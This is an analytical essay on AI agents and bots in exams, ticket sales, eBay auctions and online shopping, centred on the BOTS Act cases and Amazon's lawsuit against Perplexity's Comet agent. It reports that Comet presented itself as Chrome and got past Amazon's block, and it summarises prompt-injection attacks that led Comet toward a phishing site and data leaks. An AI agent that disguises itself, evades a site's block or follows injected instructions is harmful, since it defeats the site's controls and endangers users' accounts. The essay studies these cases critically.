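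Accountancy bodies differ on online exams. The Association of Taxation Technicians still holds them, monitors candidates by webcam and disqualifies anyone caught using AI. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales allows some online exams but says very few high-stakes ones rely on remote supervision. Cheating in the profession predates AI agents. In 2022 the accountancy firm EY agreed to pay a $100 million fine in the United States after employees cheated on ethics exams and the firm misled investigators.

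### What remote proctoring can catch

Remote exams rely on much the same supervision as Chess.com's Proctor. The lockdown browser should stop an ordinary browser agent on the exam computer, but it doesn't stop a phone or a helper outside the camera's view.

Chess.com can also compare a suspect's moves with an engine's, but examiners have no equivalent check. A correct answer to a tax question looks the same whoever worked it out, and a candidate who gets 80% right may have studied. Exams therefore depend more on cameras.

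ACCA and the council had both run remote exams for years and decided to end them despite expecting complaints, which suggests that monitoring by camera was not good enough. Neither gave an error rate in its announcement, so it is hard to say how often remote proctoring misses cheats or leads to honest people being accused.

Some ACCA students planned to watch whether pass rates fell after March 2026. This would be a useful start, but nervousness or long journeys could also lower pass rates. ACCA could learn more by comparing the results of people who took some exams remotely and others in a centre before the change. If they did much better remotely on papers of similar difficulty, and the gap was largest on the papers where AI does best, cheating would be the most likely explanation.

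Remote proctoring also raises legal questions. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that monitor students during tests as high-risk (Constantin, 2026, *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*). The law permits these systems but puts extra duties on those who make and use them. It has banned emotion recognition in education since February 2025, so exam providers in the EU cannot use software that claims to read guilt or nervousness in a candidate's face.

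### Disabled, working and distant students

The main objection to supervised rooms is that some people can't easily get to them. CVC warns that a return to in-person proctoring or handwritten exams would most hurt working adults, disabled students and others who depend on online study. Mills reports that 57% of California's community college courses in 2023 were fully online. Many of the students have jobs or children and can't visit a campus regularly, and some disabled students learn better at home.

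The exceptions offered by ACCA and the Law School Admission Council address part of this objection, because they cover candidates with a documented medical need and some who live far away. They do much less for someone who can't take a day off work. Distance can also be a serious burden for people who don't qualify. PQ magazine quotes an ACCA student who faced a 280-mile round trip, and others who complained that Northern Ireland had one centre and Devon and Cornwall had none. ACCA's exception, as Hatfield described it, applies to countries without centres, so it wouldn't help a student in Cornwall. A 180-mile rule like the LSAT's wouldn't help the student facing the 280-mile round trip, because the centre is 140 miles away.

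More generous exceptions would help these people but would also attract cheats. It is probably best to spend more on each remote candidate. Having people closely watch 10,400 candidates would be very expensive, but doing so for a few hundred is quite feasible. More test centres would also help, and would not require anyone to prove a disability or measure a journey.

A university has an easier choice than a professional body because it can supervise part of a course and leave the rest online. The University of Bath uses a "two lane model", which *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) describes with approval. Each assessment either takes place in a closed, AI-free setting or assumes that students will use AI. This eliminates unsupervised tests that ban AI, which mainly penalise students who obey the ban. An online student might then have to travel twice a year instead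 of twice a week.

Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reports that England's university regulator, where Fleming is a director, expects "secure" assessment, which in many cases will mean testing without AI. The think tank Policy Exchange wants universities to end unsupervised remote exams "immediately", according to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026). A provost argues in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) that "going analogue" tests students' skills poorly. That is a fair criticism of a three-hour handwritten paper in a subject where everyone works on a computer, but it applies less to presentations and practical tests, which Fleming and Harrison-Graves also count among the AI-free options.

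Universities can leave practice quizzes unsupervised if they stop counting them towards the grade. Students would then have little reason to have an agent take the quizzes, much as Advent of Code's participants gained little from cheating after the contest removed its global leaderboard. Some students will use agents anyway, and McMaster University warns that they may look successful until they reach a supervised exam unprepared.

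## Event tickets and the law against ticket bots

The reason to keep bots out of ticket sales is that many tickets cost less than buyers would pay. The buyer's skill doesn't matter, whereas an examiner has to know who did the work. Suppose a hall sells 10,000 seats at $60 each but could have sold them all at $150. The performer may have chosen the lower price to reward loyal fans or to let in people who can't afford $150. But anyone who gets a ticket for $60 can resell it for $150 and keep the $90 difference.

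More people want tickets at $60 than there are seats, so the quickest buyers usually get them. A limit of four tickets per person spreads the seats among at least 2,500 buyers, but only if nobody buys through extra accounts.

In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleges that Elite Events, a Georgia broker, bought 409 tickets to one Tate McRae concert through at least 55 accounts. It paid $50 to $75 for each and resold them for about $120 to $200. One of its owners had emailed more than fifty employees and hired buyers, telling them to "buy all we can".

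### What the BOTS Act forbids

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, became law in December 2016. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 114–274* (2016) mentions bots only in its acronym. It makes two things illegal.

The first is to circumvent a security measure, access control or other technological control on a ticket website. The ban applies to "any person", but only if the ticket seller uses the control to enforce a posted ticket limit or to protect its posted "purchasing order rules", which presumably include the rules of an online queue. The event must be open to the public, in a venue that holds more than 200 people, and advertised or sold across state lines.

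The second is to sell or offer a ticket that someone obtained in this way. The ban applies only if the seller took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. The Act counts the right to buy a ticket later as a ticket, so it also covers the sale of presale codes.

The Act makes exceptions for investigating violations and for security research. The FTC and state officials enforce it, and the maximum fine is $53,088 per violation, according to the National Law Review.

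Automation itself is therefore legal. The Act does not protect a seller that posts no limits or order rules, no matter how many bots use its site. A person who evades a posted limit by hand can also break the law.

### Key Investment Group and the April 2026 ruling

Key Investment Group, a Baltimore broker, disputed the last point. In July 2025 it sued the FTC to try to prevent an enforcement case. According to TicketNews (2025), the broker complained that the agency was treating the routine use of several accounts "as if it were the same as running ticket-buying bots".

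The FTC sued Key the next month. It alleges that Key obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts, many under invented names and hundreds bought from strangers. Ticketmaster tries to link purchases by name, billing address, card number and IP address (the number that identifies a computer online), and sometimes texts the buyer a code. Key allegedly used thousands of card numbers, hid its IP addresses, and received the codes on SIM boxes, which hold many phone SIM cards.

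Key asked the court to dismiss the case because it had not used bots. Judge George Levi Russell III of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland refused in April 2026. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), he held that "any person" has its plain meaning and that a law's acronym cannot narrow its text. He added that people working together could cause the same harm as bots. Two senators, one of whom had drafted the Act, told the court that they had never meant it to cover only bots.

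At this stage the judge had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true, so he did not find that Key broke the law. He also left open whether Ticketmaster had condoned Key's methods. The Daily Record's *Taylor Swift Eras ticket markup case* (2026) reports that he let Key's lawsuit against the FTC continue, and the FTC asked him in May to reconsider that decision.

The ruling fits the purpose of a ticket limit, because a fan who misses out when one company uses 277 accounts is no better off if employees rather than bots bought the tickets.

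### The margin on a ticket

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that Key bought 379,776 tickets in fourteen months for nearly $57 million and received about $64 million from resales. Key had resold only "a portion" of the tickets, so the $7 million difference, about $18 per ticket bought, compares the income from some tickets with the cost of all of them.

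The complaint also gives figures that match, for tickets to 3,261 live performances and for a smaller set of Taylor Swift concerts:

| Tickets | Number | Average cost | Average resale price | Margin per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live performances, June 2022 to December 2023 | 321,286 | $145.53 | $163.15 | $17.62 |
| Taylor Swift, March to August 2023 | 2,280 | $326.74 | $860.52 | $533.78 |

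Key's average markup was thus only 12%, before staff and other running costs. The Swift tickets were less than 1% of the total but earned roughly a fifth of the margin. A broker doesn't know in advance which events will be that profitable, so it has good reason to buy tickets to thousands of them.

### What brokers have paid

In January 2021, four years after the Act became law, the FTC brought its first cases under it, against three brokers that the agency said had used bots. The Department of Justice announced penalties of $16 million, $11.2 million and $4.4 million, a total of $31.6 million. The FTC reported that the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the full amount. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, they had bought 155,854 tickets through 1,456 accounts.

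Elite Events settled in July 2026. The FTC announced a penalty of more than $10.7 million, but the company and its owners have to pay only $300,000 of it unless they lied about their finances. Elite hired hundreds of buyers, many of them abroad, so a law that banned only automation might have missed most of what it did.

| Case | Penalty | Amount to be paid | Tickets | Payment per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
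| Three brokers, 2021 | $31.6 million | $3.7 million | 155,854 | $23.74 |
| Elite Events, 2026 | $10.7 million | $0.3 million | 86,869 | $3.45 |

The FTC alleges that Elite made over $3.5 million from those 86,869 tickets, or about $40 each. If that is right, the company kept more than nine-tenths of its profit after the fine. The settlement also permanently bars its owners from using multiple accounts to get around ticket limits, which may cost them more than the fine.

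A court order doesn't always stop the evasion, though. Taylor Kurth, one of Key's executives, agreed to a consent decree with Washington State in 2018 over software that evaded Ticketmaster's controls. The FTC alleges that he and his colleagues kept evading them.

The maximum fine for one violation is more than Elite's average profit on 1,300 tickets, so the statutory penalties are high enough. But cases are rare, and brokers can't pay the fines. The FTC could reduce both problems by suing earlier, before a broker has bought 80,000 tickets and spent the proceeds.

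### Ticketmaster's part

Ticketmaster could stop many of these purchases itself. In the Springsteen sale, Key's 277 accounts bought 1,530 tickets, an average of 5.5 per account, when the limit was four. Some accounts must therefore have individually exceeded the limit, which a seller can detect without linking accounts.

Ticketmaster, like a poker site that collects fees from bots, earns money from the brokers it is supposed to stop. It charges a fee on the first sale and, if the broker resells the ticket on its site, charges both the seller and the buyer again. An internal slide from 2018, which the FTC reproduces in its complaint against Key, lists 3,188 accounts under Key's name. On the same slide, Ticketmaster warned of a "serious negative economic impact" from applying an eight-ticket limit across the board.

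In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, the concert company Live Nation. They allege that the companies let brokers exceed ticket-purchase limits and supplied some of them with software that helped them do so. *FTC and AGs Rally for Fans in Ticketmaster and Live Nation Lawsuit* (Singer, Chun and Stempson, 2025) quotes an admission in an internal email that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy". Ticketmaster collected $3.7 billion in resale fees from 2019 to 2024.

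Live Nation denies wrongdoing. Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*, reports the company's argument that Congress wrote the Act to protect ticket sellers from brokers, not to punish sellers whose defences fail. The company says Ticketmaster blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025. Like the poker sites' counts of banned bots, this figure doesn't include attempts that succeeded, and a single program can make thousands of attempts.

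Its better argument is that some sellers may drop their ticket limits if having them creates a risk of being sued, because a seller with no limits can't be liable under the Act. But the FTC's case also depends on Ticketmaster's part in reselling the tickets, so a seller could keep its limits and avoid much of the risk by refusing to resell tickets for brokers it knows have broken those limits. Live Nation replies that sellers might instead close their resale services and push fans towards less safe ones.

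A judge refused to dismiss the case in September 2026. In *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, Houghton (2026) reports that the FTC has proposed a trial in April 2028 and Live Nation has proposed October 2028.

### One fan with one agent

Suppose a fan tells an AI agent to buy two tickets when the limit is four. The agent logs in to her only account, waits in the queue and pays with her card. It has not exceeded a limit or evaded a control, so she has probably not broken the BOTS Act. The April ruling hurts Key but helps her, because it makes circumvention the test, whether a person or a program buys the tickets.

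Her position is less clear if the site asks for proof that she is human and the agent supplies it. She could argue that she stayed within the ticket limit, but the seller could argue that the agent bypassed a check that protects its limits and its queue. No case has settled this yet. The FTC is unlikely to pursue someone over two tickets, but the company that makes the agent might be at greater legal risk if it designed the agent to defeat such checks.

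Ticketmaster's purchase policy, in force since August 2025, bans multiple accounts, false information and any attempt to circumvent a ticket limit. An agent buying two tickets through its user's own account does none of these. But Ticketmaster's general terms of use have long prohibited buying with automated software, so the purchase could breach the user's contract with Ticketmaster. Breaching a written term does not in itself circumvent a technological control, though a seller might also sue under the computer access statute that Amazon has used against Perplexity.

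Ticketmaster's controls could also stop her by accident, because they are designed to block multiple purchases for one event from the same IP address. If thousands of fans use agents that run on one AI company's servers, those agents may share a few addresses and look like a single broker. Hiding the address would solve the problem, but the FTC accuses Key of doing that, among other things. A seller that wants to admit such agents will need a way to tell whom each one is buying for.

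Bloomberg Government's *FTC Scrutinizes Ticketmaster Efforts to Stop Resale Bots* (2025) quotes Ticketmaster's related objection that, under the FTC's reading of the law, anyone with several accounts could be liable. This seems exaggerated, because owning two accounts does not by itself evade a ticket limit. But a parent who uses both to buy eight tickets for a family outing may well be evading a limit of four.

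### Remedies that do not depend on spotting bots

A lottery removes the advantage of speed. Suppose a seller has 20,000 tickets and allows two per winner. If 90,000 fans enter once each and a broker enters 10,000 times under false names, the broker can expect a tenth of the tickets, or 2,000. In a first-come sale, the same 10,000 accounts could take all 20,000 if they were fast enough. The broker's false entries lower an honest fan's chance of winning only from 11% to 10%, and she gains nothing by sending an agent to enter for her.

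But a lottery still needs a way to detect when several entries come from the same person. At a profit of $90 a ticket, each false entry in this example is worth $18 on average, and the broker can reuse the account the next week. Key's 13,000 accounts suggest that names and phone numbers are cheap enough to make this worthwhile. Personhood credentials would make it harder for one person to enter many times.

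Named tickets restrict resale instead. The Glastonbury festival prints the buyer's photograph on each ticket and doesn't allow transfers, so a broker would struggle to resell one. This would have made resale hard for Elite, which bought tickets in the names of its own staff. Named tickets also slow entry and cause trouble for fans who fall ill, since people often buy months ahead. Sellers can help these fans by taking tickets back or running an exchange at the original price. Ticketmaster already has a feature that lets fans resell at face value but not above it.

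A cap on resale prices leaves tickets transferable but makes reselling them less profitable. If Key had been limited to 10% above cost, its margin on a Swift ticket would have fallen from $534 to at most $33. The cap could also have sharply reduced its profit on other tickets, even though its average markup was only 12%, because that average may combine large gains and losses. For example, a broker who pays $150 a ticket, gains $100 on half of them and loses $65 on the rest makes $17.50 a ticket on average. With a 10% cap, he would gain only $15 on the profitable tickets and lose $25 a ticket on average, so he would stop. Ireland banned resale above face value for many events in 2021. Caps are hard to enforce because sellers can move to foreign websites or take part of the payment in cash.

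The performer can also charge more. Key made $437 a ticket at one of Swift's Las Vegas concerts but less than $14 at the Springsteen concert. Springsteen's prices may have been closer to what buyers would pay, although weaker demand could also explain the difference. Auctions that Ticketmaster ran in the 2000s provide more direct evidence. The economists Aditya Bhave and Eric Budish found that these auctions roughly doubled performers' revenue and, on average, left resellers almost no profit.

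Higher prices stop brokers by giving their profit to the performer, but fans who can't afford $150 still miss the concert. A performer who charges $60 so that those fans can come would do better to sell named tickets by lottery and give refunds to people who can't attend. Brokers would then gain little from extra accounts, and the seller would have no reason to care whether a fan or her AI agent filled in the entry form.

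## Online shops and auctions

Unlike ticket lotteries, online auctions often reward speed, because someone who bids at the last moment can win for less than another bidder would have paid.

### Bidding in the last second

On eBay, a bidder enters the most she is willing to pay, and eBay's software bids for her, going only one small step above the next-highest bidder's maximum. eBay calls this proxy bidding. The auction ends at a fixed time.

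Suppose a collector values a camera at $100. She enters a maximum bid of $60 on eBay and plans to raise it if someone outbids her. In the last second, a rival's program enters a maximum of $80. With $1 bid increments, eBay's software bids $61 for the rival, and the auction ends before she can respond. If the program had entered the $80 a day earlier, she would have raised her maximum to $100 and won for $81. The late bid therefore costs the seller $20, and the camera goes to the person who values it less.

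The collector could have protected herself by entering $100 at the start, because the proxy system would have answered the program's bid instantly. eBay has long advised people to bid their maximum early, but many experienced bidders wait until the last moment, a practice known as sniping. *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels, 2002) explains why. An early bid against someone like the collector only prompts her to raise hers. Sniping also helps antiques dealers hide their knowledge, because amateurs who see an expert bidding may guess that the item is valuable.

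People can snipe without a program. In Roth and Ockenfels's survey of eBay users who had bid in the last minute of an auction, more than 90% of respondents never used sniping software. But the typical respondent estimated that 10% of their late bids arrived after the close, and that 10% of the time something came up that kept them from bidding. If those problems are independent, a person succeeds in placing about 81% of planned snipes. eSnipe, a service that placed late bids for its customers, succeeded about 95% of the time in September 2000, though customers still had to decide what the item was worth.

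eBay tolerated all this. A help page from 1999 explained that it would not accept complaints about sniping. In December 2000 eSnipe itself changed hands in an eBay auction for $35,877.77, and the winning bid arrived 14 seconds before the end.

Amazon, which also ran auctions at the time, used a different closing rule. If a bid arrived in the last ten minutes, the auction continued until ten minutes had passed without another. The collector would then have had time to answer the program and win for $81. Roth and Ockenfels compared 240 auctions on each site:

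| Last bid arrived within | eBay, fixed close | Amazon, extended close |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour of the deadline | 68% | 23% |
| 10 minutes | 55% | 12% |
| 1 minute | 37% | 0.4% |
| 10 seconds | 12% | 0% |

Amazon's deadline here is the one that would have applied without the late bid. Experienced bidders bid later than beginners on eBay but slightly earlier on Amazon, which suggests that they had learned when to bid under each rule. The two sites may have attracted different people, but a laboratory experiment that randomly assigned bidders to the two rules found the same pattern.

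With extended closing, the collector still has to watch the auction. Dealers may also prefer a fixed close because it helps them hide what they know, so antiques sellers who extend closing could lose some of their best-informed bidders. For most other goods, a site can remove most of programs' advantage over people by changing its closing rule, without detecting any programs.

### eBay's rule on buying agents

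eBay has taken a harder line on agents that shop. Its user agreement already banned robots, scrapers and "other automated means" of using the site without its permission. The version that PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI 'Buy-For-Me' Agents* said would take effect on 20 February 2026 lists some examples. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI "Buy For Me" Agents* sets the two versions side by side. The additions are "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" (programs run by large language models) and any process "that attempts to place orders without human review".

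The old wording already covered an agent that logs in and buys, so the new wording changed less than news headlines made it seem. Read literally, the old wording also covered sniping programs.

eBay's new wording leaves some doubt about whether people may use agents that ask for approval before each purchase. An agent that fills a basket and waits for its user's approval does not place orders without human review, but it may still count as an "LLM-driven bot". An agent that only searches listings may also count as one.

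eBay had first put similar language in its robots.txt file, where a website tells automated visitors what they may do, as Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025) reported. "Checkouts are strictly for human users," the file declares, according to TechSpot. It can't stop an agent that ignores it. EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision* adds that the file blocks some AI companies by name, including Perplexity, while the user agreement names none.

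The exception for agents that have eBay's permission may be the most important part of the clause. Shopifreaks' *eBay bans unapproved agentic shopping bots from its platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI has permission and that Google, Amazon and Perplexity do not. This comes from one news site in January 2026, so it is less certain than the clause itself. If the report is right, eBay objects only to agents it hasn't approved, and "strictly for human users" overstates the rule.

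### Amazon's complaint against Perplexity

Amazon has taken Perplexity to court. A letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), gives Amazon's side of how the dispute began. In November 2024, Perplexity was buying goods for its customers through a few Amazon accounts of its own, which could make returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of Amazon's shop until the companies reached an agreement.

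In August 2025 Amazon found that the AI agent in Comet, Perplexity's browser, was shopping in customers' accounts. Comet's user-agent string, the line of text a browser sends to websites to identify itself, named Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent and blocked the agent when Perplexity refused. According to Amazon's letter to Perplexity, the company released a version that got around the block within 24 hours.

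Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and refusing to stop when asked. Amazon sued mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and under a similar California law.

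On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction to keep Comet's agent out while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity, even if its customers had. Stays during the appeal kept the order from taking effect (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, 2026).

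### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, overturned the injunction. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The three judges decided that Amazon would probably fail to prove access, so they didn't need to decide whether Perplexity was authorised.

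Their reasoning depends on how Comet works, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The browser runs on the shopper's computer and fetches a page from Amazon. Comet's agent, called the Assistant, takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers with the shopper's request. Those servers send back instructions, such as which button to click, and the browser carries them out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

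The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person or company. The Assistant is neither, so it could not be the one accessing Amazon. The Supreme Court had defined access in an earlier case as entering a computer system. The judges concluded that the shopper enters Amazon's system with the Assistant's help, while Perplexity only receives pictures and sends advice.

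In the dispute covered by *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Perplexity compared its Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does much more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper. The judges did not choose between these comparisons.

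Amazon's best precedent was Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 decision by the same court. Power ran a website that brought together people's social media accounts, and it accessed Facebook with its users' permission. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked it, but Power got around the block. The court held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. Amazon had also warned and blocked Perplexity, which had also got around the block.

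The judges in Amazon's case distinguished it from Power's by who had contacted the website. Cooley explains that Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer. The 2016 court had also assumed that Power accessed Facebook and spent most of its analysis on permission. The judges in Amazon's case therefore did not change the earlier rule. They held only that Perplexity had probably not done anything that required Amazon's permission, and did not hold that a shopper's permission is enough.

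The judges also considered a case about a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to users. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) notes that they thought the Assistant did more than collect data passively, so neither precedent fitted well. They ruled for Perplexity partly because the CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the accused. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, Perplexity's customers could be guilty of helping. The judges doubted that Congress had wanted to make criminals of people who shop with an AI browser.

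Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court.

The ruling rests on which computer contacts Amazon. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that many agents are moving to their makers' servers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, works on its own virtual computer. If such an agent buys the same toothpaste for the same person, its maker's machines contact Amazon directly. The judges expressly said that different facts could lead to a different result.

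Wu would ask whether the agent is acting for the shopper or for the company that runs it. A company whose agent follows the shopper's instructions would share her right to access the site, but would lose it if it used her account for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product. This test better captures what matters to the shopper, but it is harder for Amazon to apply because Amazon can see the agent's clicks but not the shopper's instructions. The court's test also has a drawback, since it favours agents that run on shoppers' own computers. Those agents are the hardest to tell apart from people because their requests come from the same home IP address as the shopper's.

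### What Amazon can still do

According to a footnote in the opinion, Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service, which let it close the accounts of people who use forbidden agents. Wu finds nothing in the court record to suggest that Amazon has closed any accounts over the Assistant. Closing them would punish its own customers, some of whom probably spend thousands of dollars a year.

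In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether the ruling means Amazon could sue those customers, if they are the ones accessing its site. He worries that websites would then fill their terms with restrictions that ordinary people would break without knowing it, but he also sees why the law might respect a shop's clearly stated wishes.

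A website can win a contract claim even if its hacking claim fails. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) gives the example of hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn. hiQ won an important appeal under the CFAA, but the district court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. Perplexity's position is different because the shoppers hold the accounts. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had also accepted its terms or had wrongly led customers to break them.

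Amazon could also argue that Perplexity interferes with its servers (trespass to chattels), or that it broke copyright law's rules against circumvention by getting past Amazon's block. Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with buying software. Goldman wonders whether that case means Amazon should win on other grounds, or whether the new ruling implies that Ticketmaster should have pursued the brokers instead.

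Amazon may also keep blocking the Assistant by technical means. Its engineers had developed a "digital fingerprint" for Comet from network traffic and browser data, according to a declaration that Wu cites. But Amazon's first block lasted less than a day, and the ruling removed the legal threat that might have made Perplexity respect another block.

### The claimed right to use an agent

The economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas argue that people should have a right to use agents on any site they may use themselves. Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, lists their four conditions:

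- The agent works through the user's own browser and login.
- It acts only at the user's direction.
- It identifies itself as an AI agent acting for a particular user.
- It collects no more data than the transaction needs.

They argue that shoppers are already allowed to hire a personal shopper, install an extension that finds coupons, or visit ten shops before buying. An agent can compare a thousand kettles, which few people can do, and it has no reason to prefer the one listed first.

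PPC Land's *Why your AI agent can't book flights yet* (2026) describes Fradkin and Imas's worry that platforms will offer "bowling-shoe agents" while blocking the ones people bring themselves. The term refers to the shoes that bowling alleys rent out. Those fit well enough, but a shopping agent chosen by the shop may serve the shop's interests over the buyer's. Fradkin and Imas accept that agents bring security risks, so they would let platforms set security standards and certify agents, but not ban all agents or allow only the platform's own.

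Comet did not meet the third condition. The Assistant used the shopper's browser and, according to the court, acted at her direction, but it presented itself as Chrome. The rule that Fradkin and Imas designed to protect agents would therefore not have protected Comet as it then operated. Whether Comet met the fourth condition is in dispute. Amazon said in its letter that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords, payment details and shopping histories.

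Rinehart objects that such a right would override private contracts and force companies to rebuild their systems before anyone has settled on standards. The objection about rebuilding is more persuasive against a duty to build special interfaces for agents, because an agent that uses the ordinary website needs only permission.

Rinehart's objection about scale is stronger. A human personal shopper is slow, but a company can run a million copies of an agent at once. Shops could limit the number of requests per account, since a user with one account has little need to make more requests than a person could make in a busy afternoon. This would restrict the behaviour that causes trouble, whether it comes from a person or an agent. It wouldn't help if thousands of users each sent an agent to the same sale in the same minute. Rinehart also notes that travel agents owe legal duties to their clients,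 which an AI company might not.

### Amazon's case

Amazon argues that an app that buys things for people should "operate openly" and respect a shop's decision not to take part. Its examples include food delivery apps, which need restaurants' cooperation, and travel sites, which need airlines' cooperation. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app has its own storefront and customers, while the Assistant uses an account that Amazon gave the shopper. Still, it shows that many businesses already expect what Amazon is asking for.

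Amazon's strongest argument is security. An agent acts on what it reads, so someone can hide instructions in a web page that the agent may follow. Human personal shoppers are not vulnerable to this attack, called prompt injection, in the same way. Kaba cites security researchers who got Comet to visit an obvious phishing site and ask its user for bank details. Kaba also cites an attack that could make Comet leak data after a single click. A flaw in a popular agent simultaneously endangers every account the agent can open, while a careless human shopper endangers only one. Amazon could respond much faster if it knew which orders came from that agent.

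Disclosure would help with that and would be almost no burden to an honest shopper. It would also let Amazon see whether agents cause more returns, fraud or complaints than people do. Without disclosure, Amazon had to spend money identifying Comet, and again after Perplexity changed it.

Amazon's argument about quality is weaker. Amazon complains in the letter that the Assistant may not choose the best price or delivery method, and cannot add an item to a delivery that is already on its way to being packed. Even if these faults are real, the shopper chose the Assistant and can stop using it. The appeal judges made much the same point, and thought shoppers would blame the Assistant for a bad purchase. They also found that Amazon had presented limited evidence of cybersecurity harm, but this doesn't show that agents are safe.

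But an agent that identifies itself can lose access, as TomWikiAssist did on Wikipedia. SCC Online notes that an honest user-agent string would have let Amazon block the Assistant, so Perplexity had a strong commercial reason not to send one. Amazon then got none of the security benefit of disclosure.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, addresses this problem by combining disclosure with a right to enter. It would require large platforms to admit authorised agents from other companies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Under the June draft, as summarised by Warner (2026), agents would have to register with the FTC to use the large platforms, and the FTC would evaluate each agent within 180 days.

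The bill, which is not law, would give Amazon an identified agent that someone had checked, and give shoppers an agent that Amazon had not picked. But an agent may change several times in the six months before the FTC finishes reviewing it. Tech Policy Press's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* also warns that the European Union has struggled to enforce similar duties on Apple and Meta.

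### Shoppers or advertising

Perplexity says Amazon's real concern is money. In a post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it accused Amazon of being "more interested in serving you ads, sponsored results", and of steering people towards unplanned purchases. Perplexity has an interest in saying so, but an agent that ignores sponsored results does threaten Amazon's income from them.

Whether a shop gains from banning AI agents depends on how many of their users leave. Suppose a hypothetical shop earns $5 from an average order and another $3 from advertisers who want the shopper's attention. If it admits agents that ignore adverts, it earns $5 on each of their orders. If it bans them, it earns $8 per order from agent users who go back to shopping by hand, and nothing from those who leave. The ban increases the shop's earnings if fewer than three in eight of these users leave.

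A ban is therefore too risky for a shop with many close rivals, but not for one that people find hard to do without. This roughly fits what shops have done. Amazon and eBay have restricted outside agents, while Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart helped Google develop a common standard for agents that shop, according to Rinehart. But Walmart is large, and helping to write a standard is also a way to control what agents may do.

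The bans would look different if they aimed to protect human shoppers from faster machines. A person loses nothing when someone else's agent buys toothpaste, because the shop has plenty. People lose when agents buy up a new games console, but a limit per customer deals with that more directly, though the BOTS Act backs such limits only for tickets. At auctions, where a program can beat a person to the only camera, eBay refused to hear complaints about sniping. However, sniping probably cost eBay money too, because it lowered the prices on which eBay charged fees, so eBay has not always banned practices that reduced its income.

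Amazon's own conduct also counts against its argument that every shop should decide which agents to admit. Its agent Buy for Me buys from other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers, and Wu cites a report that some brands were upset to find their products in it without their permission. eBay's ban also covers Buy for Me.

The security risk is still real. A shop can have both a good reason and a profit motive for the same rule, and one can tell them apart by how broad the rule is. Under Pattison and colleagues' test, a rule passes only if no milder measure could achieve its aim. A requirement that agents identify themselves passes, because Amazon can't respond to a hijacked agent it can't identify. A right to suspend an agent with a known flaw also passes. A ban on every outside agent, including those that identify themselves and pass a security check, fails, and the most likely reason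 for wanting one is to avoid losing advertising revenue.

People who shop by hand may still end up paying more. If advertising helps pay for cheap delivery and agent users stop seeing adverts, the shop may raise its prices for everyone. It could instead charge a small fee on orders placed through agents, which would recover the lost income and let shoppers decide whether the agent was worth the fee.

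Shopify, which provides online checkouts for many smaller shops, already uses a milder rule that requires buying agents to have a person review the order. This protects users if a hijacked agent tries to buy something they never wanted, and it works just as well when the agent has ignored the adverts.

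## Stock exchanges, where automated traders are admitted under controls

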